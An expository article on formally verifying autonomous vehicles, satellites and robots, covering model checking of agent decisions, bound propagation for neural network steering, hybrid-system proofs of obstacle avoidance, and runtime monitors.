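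Some rules involve distances, which on-off alerts don't include. To check that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues built a model with positions, speeds and headings. In it, an intruder flew straight at the aircraft, and the agent took avoiding action once its sensor detected the intruder. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet from the intruder at every range tested.

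They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a 20,000-foot sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly. Giving it a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet. All three distances satisfy the rule, but the model still overestimated the closest approach by 109 feet, which could matter in a closer encounter.

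Adding physical detail can also make a check less general. The distance model covered only one kind of encounter, at constant altitude with an intruder that never changed course. The simpler model, which had only an on-off alert, covered every encounter that could trigger the alert, but it could not be used to check how close the aircraft came to each other. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

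### Satellites with broken thrusters

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. The programmers had not written the code with verification in mind, and they had already tested it in simulation and on hardware. Each satellite had three thrusters, and each thruster had two fuel lines so the agent could switch lines if one broke.

The first property was that the agent would eventually believe it was holding its position in the formation. This cannot hold unconditionally, because the software that plans the satellite's path might never supply a plan. Dennis and colleagues therefore assumed that the agent would always get a plan when it asked for one, and that carrying out the plan would always lead it to believe it had arrived. When no faults were possible, AJPF checked the property in ten seconds, exploring 33 states.

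When any of the three thrusters could break, they checked a weaker property, that the agent would eventually believe either that it was holding its position or that it had a broken thruster. The check took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes. They also showed, for one thruster, that the satellite would recover if switching fuel lines always worked. With all three, the formula was too complex to check in a reasonable time.

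Verification led them to add plans for situations that testing had missed, such as a thruster breaking after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster failing again. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another bug from the satellite work, in which a satellite that was ordered to move somewhere else while recovering from a fault could try to go to two places at once.

### Correct choices and false beliefs

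These proofs show that the agent makes the right choices given its beliefs, but not that the beliefs are true or that the actions work. A conventional safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, while the agent version requires that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never detected anyone, it would eventually believe it had visited every square. To prove that it would actually find the person, they had to assume that its sensors worked, that its beliefs about its own location were correct, and that the person stayed still. The proof fails without the last assumption because the person might always be in a different square from the robot.

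Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for accepting the weaker guarantee. First, no model of the real world is perfect, so a proof about real outcomes would depend on assumptions that are hard to see. Second, people judge each other in a similar way. We generally regard a pilot as acting safely if she considers the information she has and competently chooses the safest option. Their method can also distinguish a machine that causes harm by mistake from one that knowingly chooses a dangerous action.

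That distinction is useful to a certifier, but it leaves out much of the risk. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath had lost track of that person. A BDI agent with the same false belief could have pulled over too, even if it had passed every check on its decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that somebody has to assess the accuracy of the agent's beliefs separately.

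### False alarms and too many states

AJPF usually gives the agent every combination of percepts, including some that may never occur. A property that holds for all of them will hold for whichever ones do occur, but if the check fails, the reported path may be impossible in practice. Dennis and colleagues checked an adaptive cruise control agent in cases where the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They point out that a broken sensor could report this, so it's not obvious that engineers should exclude such cases.

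Engineers can deal with a false alarm by adding an assumption to the formula, as with the satellites' path planning. A regulator can then see the assumption and ask for evidence that it is true. Other restrictions are less visible. Dennis and colleagues listed the possible percepts by hand, so they could have missed one. For the satellites, they also treated reasoning as instantaneous and let percepts change only when the agent acted, so the check did not cover new information that arrived while the agent was still deciding.

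Ten yes-or-no percepts have 1,024 combinations, and each additional percept doubles the number. The agent may also face a new combination every time it acts. Checking each state is slow as well, because AJPF has to run the agent's code in full. In 2012, the successful fuel check executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions to cover its 365 states. Newer computers are much faster, but a few more percepts would cancel that speedup.

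Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) ran into this limit in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, which studies lines of vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader. They used AJPF to check the agent in a single following vehicle. One property they checked was that the vehicle never starts changing lane to join the line unless it believes the leader has agreed. Although the agent had relatively few percepts, some checks took around 12 hours, and checking a whole line this way was infeasible.

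The verified version of the agent also lacked two procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and one for breaking it up if the delay continued. AJPF could not verify any property when these were included. This is a serious limitation, because a platoon needs those procedures when something has gone wrong.

AJPF also can't check deadlines. Kamali and colleagues used another model checker, Uppaal, to check how long vehicles took to join and leave the line. Two years later, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) still described AJPF as resource-heavy and unable to handle timing.

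### Adding probabilities

Sensors and actions sometimes fail, so a regulator may want to know how likely a failure is. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to study a drone that searches an area and carries objects to a deposit site. The drone could miss an object, drop one, run low on battery or have an internal fault. Estimates of the time and battery charge used by individual actions came from small simulations.

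With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had about 116 million states. PRISM took about eight minutes to build it and five to 14 minutes to check each property, while simulating the mission 10,000 times took more than two weeks. The probability of completing the mission was between 0.68 and 0.76. The result is a range because the model used whole numbers for times, so Hoffmann and colleagues rounded each time both up and down. The probability of an emergency landing was about 0.06.

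PRISM can handle far more states than AJPF partly because its model is much simpler than a running program. Hoffmann and colleagues based their drone only loosely on the BDI approach. In each state, the drone uses a formula to weight its actions and takes the one with the highest weight. The team had not yet proved that the abstract model matched their simulations, so the probabilities describe the model and may not apply to a real drone.

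Dennis and colleagues hope to combine the two methods. They would like to prove, for example, that if sensor data is correct and actions succeed 98% of the time, the agent avoids states it believes are bad 97% of the time. The figures are illustrative, but a result of this kind would let a certifier work from a more realistic assumption than perfect sensors.

### Whether to require an explicit decision layer

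This approach helps little unless developers build systems with written plans that AJPF can check. Developers of self-driving cars increasingly use neural networks to choose manoeuvres as well as to recognise objects, and a trained network has no such plans. In 2013, Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote that layered designs seemed to be getting more common, but acknowledged that designs without explicit rules were still prevalent in areas such as robotics.

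The studies described here used simulators, a satellite test facility and small outdoor rovers. They show that the method can find real faults in research prototypes, but not that it is used commercially. The approach still appears in the research literature, for example in the 2025 survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, which cites the 2011 aircraft study.

One reply is that a regulator could ask for systems designed to be easier to check. Luckcuck (2021) argues in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems should use explicit rules for high-level decisions and planning, and confine machine learning to tasks that suit it better, such as recognising objects in images. He compares choosing a technique to choosing a person for the same job, where an employer would ask how to check that person's decisions and how far to trust the checks. He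 acknowledges that writing down the necessary knowledge takes extra work and that some problems are hard to express as rules.

How much a regulator would gain depends on which decisions the explicit layer makes. In aviation, many important decisions are discrete, such as whether to take off, divert or wait for clearance, and written rules cover many of them. City driving involves more judgements of degree, such as whether a gap in traffic is big enough or whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. In a layered design, a learned component would probably make those judgements and pass the answers to the explicit layer as percepts.

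A proof could still be useful in that case. Dennis and colleagues proved that the cruise control agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car ahead, and changes lane only if it believes that doing so is safe. Other software decided what counted as safe. The proof therefore guarantees that the agent will not make either move when that software has warned that it is unsafe. This guarantee is worthwhile because the fuel bug was also a mistake in handling correct information. But a regulator who required an explicit decision layer would need separate evidence that the components supplying its beliefs were reliable.

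## Proving limits on what a neural network can output

The components that supply a decision-making agent's beliefs are often neural networks, and some networks steer vehicles directly. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the layer before and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Training sets the weights. There may be millions of them, so nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do.

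A neural network's arithmetic is simple, so anyone who has the weights can calculate limits on its output. The usual technique, bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that the output cannot leave. If every value in that output range is safe, the network's output is safe for every input in the starting range.

### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input $x$, which can be anything from 0 to 2, two neurons and one output $y$:

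$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then falls back to 0 at $x=2$. Its true range is therefore 0 to 1. A tester who tried only $x=0$ and $x=2$ would see 0 both times and miss the peak.

With a large network, nobody can work out the shape of the output like this, so a verifier calculates bounds layer by layer. The crudest method keeps only the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $0 - 2 = -2$ and $2 - 0 = 2$. This range is much too wide because the method pairs the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

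A better method encloses each neuron between two straight lines and keeps $x$ in the formulas. Over this range, $h_1$ is just $x$. The other neuron bends at $x=1$. It never goes above the line $x/2$, which joins its values at the two ends, and it never goes below 0. Substituting these lines gives:

$$x - 2\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right) \;\le\; y \;\le\; x - 2(0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0 \le y \le 2$$

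The lower limit is now exact, but the upper limit is twice the true maximum because 0 is a poor approximation to $h_2$ when $x$ is well above 1. Both limits are still valid, since $h_2$ lies between its two lines at every input and $y$ must therefore lie between the limits that follow from them. This means the calculation can never pass an unsafe network, but it can fail to show that a safe one is safe, as it would here if the output were safe up to 1.5.

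Splitting the input range fixes the problem. From 0 to 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $y = x$. From 1 to 2, $h_2$ is $x-1$ and $y = 2-x$. The maximum is 1 in both halves, which is the exact answer. A split that misses the bend at $x = 1$ can also work. Three equal pieces give an upper limit of 4/3, which is good enough if the output is safe up to 1.5.

CROWN is a widely used algorithm that carries lines like these through many layers. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the lines' slopes. In the example, replacing the lower line 0 with $(x-1)/2$ gives the exact maximum of 1 without splitting. Another refinement, β-CROWN, splits on neurons instead of the input, treating a neuron's on and off states as separate cases.

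Researchers in this field call a network "certified" when the calculated limits on its output fall within the safe limits. The certificate is the result of a calculation and, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, does not mean that a regulator has approved the network.

### Steering in fog

Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN to check small networks that steer a car from camera images. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. The networks controlled only the steering, while other software kept the car, a simulated Tesla Model 3, at 20 mph.

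For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The team kept them small because bound propagation takes more computation for larger networks. When a network needed more capacity, they widened its layers instead of adding more, since extra depth made the calculated limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for the same number of neurons.

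Bound propagation needs a mathematical set of inputs, so they had to turn "fog" into one. At each position along the road, they rendered a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same camera position, then blended them pixel by pixel:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

$s$ is the strength of the fog, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). They did the same for night and low sun. The input now has one unknown number instead of thousands of unknown pixel values, so splitting works as it does in the two-neuron example. They split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces at each position. With only four pieces, the limit for one case was 1.07 times the allowed value. Splitting helped more than α-CROWN, which took far longer and gained almost nothing.

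### From lane width to steering tolerance

The calculation gives a limit on the steering, but the safety requirement is that no part of the car leaves its lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has $(3.5 - 2.164)/2 = 0.668$ m (2.19 feet) to spare on each side.

To convert this distance into a steering error, suppose that the steering angle is wrong by a constant amount $\Delta\delta$, in radians. A car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) then turns away from its proper heading at a rate of about $v\Delta\delta/L$. After $t$ seconds, its heading is wrong by $v\Delta\delta\,t/L$, and it is moving sideways at $v$ times that. Adding up the sideways movement over $T$ seconds gives a total of:

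$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Ghalan and colleagues set $y$ to 0.668 m, with $v = 8.9408$ m/s, $L = 3.005$ m and $T = 1.85$ s:

$$\Delta\delta = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.9408^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147 \text{ radians} \approx 0.84°$$

The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the tolerance is $0.84/70 = 0.0120$.

The least certain value is $T$, the time a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The team chose 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial. The highway results therefore don't independently test the tolerance, although the highway verdicts stay the same for any $T$ within a 1.7-fold range.

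They compared the tolerance with each network's average steering deviation over a whole lap, measured from the same network's steering on the clear images. They used an average because a brief jerk that soon reverses hardly moves the car. When they tried judging networks by the worst single image, they rejected some that drove cleanly. But averaging can also cancel a lasting error to the left on one stretch against an error to the right on another. A certificate in this study is a proof about average steering, and concluding from it that the car will stay in the lane relies on the estimate of $T$.

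### What the certificates got right

The team also drove every network for three laps in each condition. Clear conditions are uninformative here, because the deviation is zero by definition. The other twelve cases came out as follows:

| Training | Condition | Highway driving | Highway certificate | Arterial driving | Arterial certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | Yes | Left lane | No |
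| Clear only | Night | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| All four | Fog | Stayed in lane | Yes | Stayed in lane | No |
| All four | Night | Stayed in lane | Yes | Stayed in lane | No |
| All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane | Yes | Stayed in lane | Yes |

All six highway verdicts matched how the networks drove, including the certificate for a network trained without fog. Every certified network stayed in its lane on both roads, though one only barely did. On the arterial in low sun, the network trained on all four conditions strayed the full 2.19 feet allowed. Its certificate covered only the extra steering error due to low sun, and the network already strayed by up to 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

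The arterial results also show why intermediate strengths matter. For the network trained only in clear conditions, the average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so a calculation at full strength alone would have certified it for both. But the deviation exceeded the tolerance at intermediate strengths. It was 1.01 times the tolerance in fog of strength 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun of strength 0.60.

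Ghalan and colleagues say that these peaks explain why the car left its lane on every lap. That seems doubtful, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance. Something not reflected in the average must have pushed the car out. The calculation correctly left these cases uncertified, but perhaps for a different reason from the one that made the car fail. Driving at the intermediate strengths would settle whether the peaks are real hazards, but the team has not yet done this. Blended images may also differ from real weather. In a blend that is 41% fog, even the most distant objects keep 59% of their clear-day contrast, whereas real thin fog can hide them completely.

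In the arterial fog and night cases, the network trained on all four conditions drove cleanly but did not get a certificate. Both results are correct. Each lap had the same strength of fog or darkness everywhere, and no single strength takes the network outside the tolerance, but the certificate would have had to cover every combination of strengths at 133 positions along the road. For each condition, the team found a combination that took the average deviation to about 1.2 times the tolerance. Because these deviations came from the network's actual outputs rather than from loose limits, no correct method could have certified it.

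The conditions the car is meant to handle determine which question matters more. Real fog is patchy, so testing only uniform fog is too narrow. But the worst combination can jump from thin to thick fog and back between neighbouring positions, which weather doesn't do. A developer could ask for a certificate that covers only gradual changes.

The calculation took a few minutes for each case, about as long as driving it. A test team would have to drive $10^{133}$ combinations to cover just ten strengths at each position.

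A certificate obtained on one road may not hold on another. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks for the arterial road on all four conditions, and none passed a slightly stricter driving test. They attribute the difference to the road, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway.

### How large a network can be

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the classic test case. An early prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They took in five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and produced advice on whether to turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only about 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer.

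Verification is difficult because the bend in each neuron's ReLU function lets the neuron be either on or off. With 300 neurons, an exact method may have to consider $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of this work by splitting a neuron into on and off cases only when it has to, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls lazy splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, by letting neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them one at a time.

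Even so, the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools can now answer all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition's main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

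The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it. But a large network can be easy to verify if the question is narrow, and some of these questions let only one pixel change. Some much smaller networks were harder to verify. One set used vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, which the designers had cut down to two or three layers. The winner answered only 123 of the 200 questions about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave wrong answers on other problems, and the designers had removed most of the cases that could expose a false proof.

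The results for traffic signs are more worrying for driving. The networks were a compact type intended for computers with little power, and the tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels could make a network misread a German road sign. The winning tool found such a change in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any network safe for any image.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correct. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and 35% could be proven to stay correct.

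Software that uses bound propagation can issue a false certificate even though the underlying mathematics is sound. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact numbers when it runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A regulator would then have less need to trust the tool or its developers. Such independent checks matter more as AI starts to write the tools. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with no wrong answers.

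### When each output changes the next input

The competition mostly tests a single pass through a network. A vehicle acts on the network's output, which changes what its sensors pick up next, and this happens many times a second. To prove something about the whole journey, a verifier has to combine the network with equations for the vehicle's motion. Loose limits at one step widen the range of inputs for the next.

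*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. In one, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools have to prove that a small network controlling the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. All four did so in less than four seconds of computing. Another problem involves a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For two fixed assumptions about how the pilot responds, the tools proved that no near miss would occur if the aircraft was initially descending at 19.5 feet per second. At 25.5 feet per second, they found near misses.

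These controllers are tiny compared with the networks that tools can check in a single pass. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Progress has also been slow. The four tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. Nobody has yet solved the problem in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. The spacecraft appears to behave well in simulations, but one tool's calculated range of positions grows until it is useless. Another tool found a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds.

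Training can also speed up verification. One tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot avoiding an obstacle, but just over two seconds to verify one that researchers had trained to cope with uncertain inputs.

None of the controllers in these problems uses a camera. A closed-loop proof for a steering network like those of Ghalan and colleagues would have to cover thousands of pixel values at every step and model how the view changes as the car moves. They use averaging and an estimate of $T$ instead of such a proof.

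### No formula for a pedestrian

A proof needs a precise statement of what the network should do, so faster tools will not solve every problem. Such a statement is straightforward to write for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. An engineer can express "the other aircraft is far away" as an inequality. It is also straightforward for three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Seven tools in the 2026 competition answered all 62 questions about them.

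Nobody can write a similar condition for "this image contains a pedestrian". People differ in shape, clothing and posture, and may be half hidden behind a parked car. A formula that picked out exactly the images with pedestrians could replace the network.

Leahy and colleagues consider the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which means something different for each part of the system. For the brakes, it concerns speeds and distances, which engineers can express in equations. For the decision-making software, "pedestrian" is a belief that is either true or false, and a model checker can show that the software chooses to stop whenever it holds that belief. For the camera, a pedestrian is some pattern of pixels that nobody has defined. Proofs about braking and decisions offer little assurance if the belief is false.

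Researchers therefore prove something more limited, usually that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of an image that a person has already labelled is allowed to vary slightly. In the vision transformer problems, each pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range. Such a proof rules out sudden mistakes close to one known image, but it does not cover an image of a different pedestrian on a different street. Allowing larger changes doesn't solve this because, as Ghalan and colleagues note, a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take.

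Their blended images are more realistic, but the method works only for disturbances that they can render in matching pairs. They first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They also tried real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but these came from separate drives, so the scene and viewpoint had changed too. They gave up on rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, so the study does not cover how the networks steer in rain.

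Another approach is to describe the scene with a few numbers and have a second network generate the image from them. One set of competition problems does this for an aircraft taxiing by camera. The second network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. An engineer can then state requirements in terms of the aircraft's position. Nine tools answered all 60 questions in the set. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and someone still has to show that these include what the real camera will see.

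Proofs about perception can therefore add to testing but not replace it. They can show that a network behaves consistently around the examples its developers have collected, but developers still need data from the road to check whether those examples are representative. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes and cables. Its developers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop, tested their models in simulation, and added run-time monitors, which can guard even a network that nobody has been able to verify.

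## Monitoring at run time and joining proofs of separate parts

Each verification method covers only part of a vehicle. Model checking can cover the vehicle's explicit decisions, and bound propagation can bound a neural network's outputs, but neither shows that the tyres will grip the road. Luckcuck notes that an autonomous system combines work from several engineering disciplines, each with its own trusted verification methods, so the best method for one component may not suit another.

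Testing or simulating the whole machine covers every part at once, and even a crude simulation can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulator reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field tests. Developers can also use several methods on the same task. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes how researchers used both formal verification and simulation-based testing to examine a robot that hands table legs to a person during assembly. To make a claim about every situation, however, a developer has to verify the parts separately and then show that the results together support the claim.

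### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines results about separate components. Each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its inputs or surroundings and a guarantee about what it does when that assumption holds. The developer must then show that every assumption holds and that the guarantees together imply the property wanted for the whole system.

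Take a delivery robot that must stop before it touches any stationary obstacle in a corridor:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lights are on and obstacles are at least 20 cm tall | Always reports the nearest obstacle ahead and never overstates its distance |
| Decision | Perception never misses an obstacle or overstates its distance | Keeps the speed at or below 2 m/s, and orders full braking within 0.1 s of an obstacle coming within 1.5 m |
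| Braking | The floor is dry | Slows the robot by at least 2 m/s² as soon as the order arrives |

The robot travels at most 0.2 m before the brakes come on. Braking from speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, which is $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$ m. The robot therefore stops within 1.2 m, with 0.3 m to spare. Perception's guarantee satisfies the decision component's assumption. The other two assumptions describe the building, so they belong in the robot's operational design domain.

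Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s². The robot needs $0.2 + 2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2.2$ m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s. Every component has fulfilled its contract and all the proofs are still correct, but the conclusion is false because the braking contract covers only dry floors.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies this reasoning to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Each node has a contract written in logic, and a tool generates runtime monitors from the guarantees as a backup. The tool does not generate monitors for the assumptions, so an alarm doesn't show whether the node itself or an assumption has failed. In the example, a monitor would report that the robot was slowing too gently, but engineers would not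 know whether to replace worn brakes or keep the robot off wet floors.

### Proving that a robot can stop in time

The calculation above covers only one top speed and stationary obstacles. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove a much more general result. They treated the robot as a hybrid system, which combines step-by-step software decisions with continuous physical motion.

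In their model, the robot makes a new decision at regular intervals. It may always brake, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may accelerate along a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{vV}{b} + \left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left((v+V)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking deceleration, $A$ its maximum acceleration, $V$ the maximum speed of any obstacle, and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between decisions. The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far an obstacle could approach while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the robot accelerating for the full time $\varepsilon$ before it can react.

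The theorem says that a robot that starts at rest and follows these rules will never touch an obstacle while it is moving. It assumes that:

- no obstacle moves faster than $V$, although it may go in any direction;
- the brakes and engine perform as $b$ and $A$ state;
- the robot makes a decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds;
- the robot drives forward and its path follows the equations of motion (the published proof covers circular arcs, spirals and spinning on the spot);
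- the robot knows its own position and speed and the obstacles' positions exactly;
- the robot is a single point, so engineers have to enlarge the obstacles to allow for its real size.

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every decision. The invariant here is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance from each obstacle is greater than the first two terms of the formula, so it still has room to stop. Mitsch and colleagues supplied the invariants themselves, and KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

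A robot moving at 1 m/s, with $A = b = 1$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ s, needs 0.60 m of clearance if obstacles are stationary, but 1.70 m if they can move at 1 m/s. Allowing for moving obstacles also forces the robot to slow down. When it passes 0.25 m from a door frame, it may travel at 0.61 m/s if nothing else can move, but at only about 0.12 m/s if something might approach at 1 m/s.

The theorem allows an obstacle to run into the robot after it has stopped, so a robot could satisfy the theorem by stopping right in front of a forklift. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a stronger version in which the robot also leaves obstacles enough room to react and brake. For an obstacle that moves at 1 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s², this adds another metre to the required distance. They also proved a version for uncertain positions, which adds the largest possible position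 error.

A robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety properties, so Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that the robot can reach waypoints and cross intersections. The intersection proof assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving, because the robot could not cross if that vehicle blocked its way forever.

### From a formula to a monitor

A runtime monitor can check some of a proof's assumptions while the robot operates. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* how software generates a monitor from a formula. The monitor is a small state machine that changes state as messages arrive.

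One of their rules is that a robotic arm may grasp its target only at a chosen point. The monitor starts in a state that means "satisfied so far". When a message reports a grasp, the monitor moves to "violated so far" and stays there until it receives the gripper's position. If the gripper is near the chosen point, the monitor returns to the first state. If not, it records a permanent violation. A rule that must always hold can fail at any moment, but the monitor can confirm it only when the run ends, because a later event might still break it.

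The ROSMonitoring tool generates ROS nodes that intercept messages on channels chosen by the engineer. A separate program checks the messages against the formula, and if it finds a violation, the monitor publishes a warning that the rest of the system can react to. The monitor follows only the current run, so it avoids the enormous number of states that can make model checking infeasible, but it depends on the messages being accurate.

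### Grasping space debris

Farrell and colleagues tested their monitors on a system for removing debris from orbit. A spacecraft uses a camera to find a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, grasps it with a robotic arm and pulls the motor closer. The system was almost complete when verification began. The team wrote 20 requirements, formalised them with FRET, and then checked them with several methods.

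The team used Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, for the software that filters the camera's image and chooses the grasp. They proved, for example, that the filtered image is never empty and that the software raises a flag if it finds no possible grasp. These proofs apply to a Dafny model of the original Python program, with simplified versions of its library functions. In the model, one filter returns the unfiltered image if filtering would remove every point. The team added this step to prove that the image is never empty, so that result applies to the real software only if it also avoids returning an empty image.

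Monitors checked eight requirements, including hardware-dependent ones such as gripping force. The team neither proved nor monitored three others. They placed the camera at the required distance by hand, kept the target still before contact, and judged the arm's path by watching it. They note that a deployed system would need some way to tell whether the target was motionless.

In simulation, the system met the monitored requirements. The physical testbed used two robot arms, one of which held the target and imitated its motion in weightlessness. There, the monitors reported two violations:

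| Requirement | Original value | Problem on the testbed | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping force | 180 N | This was the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach | 100–180 N |
| Pulling distance | 0.3–0.5 m | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2–0.5 m |

The simulator had not reproduced these hardware limits. Relaxing a requirement because the machine cannot meet it is reasonable only if the new value is still good enough. The team chose the new force range through experiments, but a regulator would want evidence that 100 N is enough in orbit as well as in the laboratory.

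The team then deliberately reduced the force to 40 N, and the target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. The monitors for force and pulling distance both detected the fault, about 134 seconds after the system first registered a grasp. The team ran the monitors on log files afterwards, so the monitors couldn't have prevented the slip. Even a live warning might have come too late, because in the log the loss of grip comes right after the low force reading. The test also covered only one kind of fault, so it gives little evidence about what the monitors would miss.

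### Detecting that a proof no longer applies

Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method that generates monitors from a verified model. A monitor compares each set of sensor readings and commands with the previous set and checks whether the change is possible under the model. If an obstacle is moving faster than $V$, or the controller accelerates without enough clearance, the change does not fit the model and the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. The controller does not need to be verified, because the monitor checks each of its decisions.

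The monitor may detect a false assumption too late to help. On the wet floor, the robot's speed would fall by 0.1 m/s in the first tenth of a second of braking instead of 0.2 m/s. The monitor could detect this, but the robot would already be braking as hard as it could. The warning would mainly be useful afterwards, for making the robot travel more slowly. A glass door that the sensors cannot detect would be worse, because the monitor would receive the same false information as the controller and detect no error. It would need an independent source of information, such as another type of sensor.

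*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies a similar method to Autoware, an open-source self-driving platform also used on real vehicles. The study covers the component that receives a planned path, given as waypoints with positions and speeds, and calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

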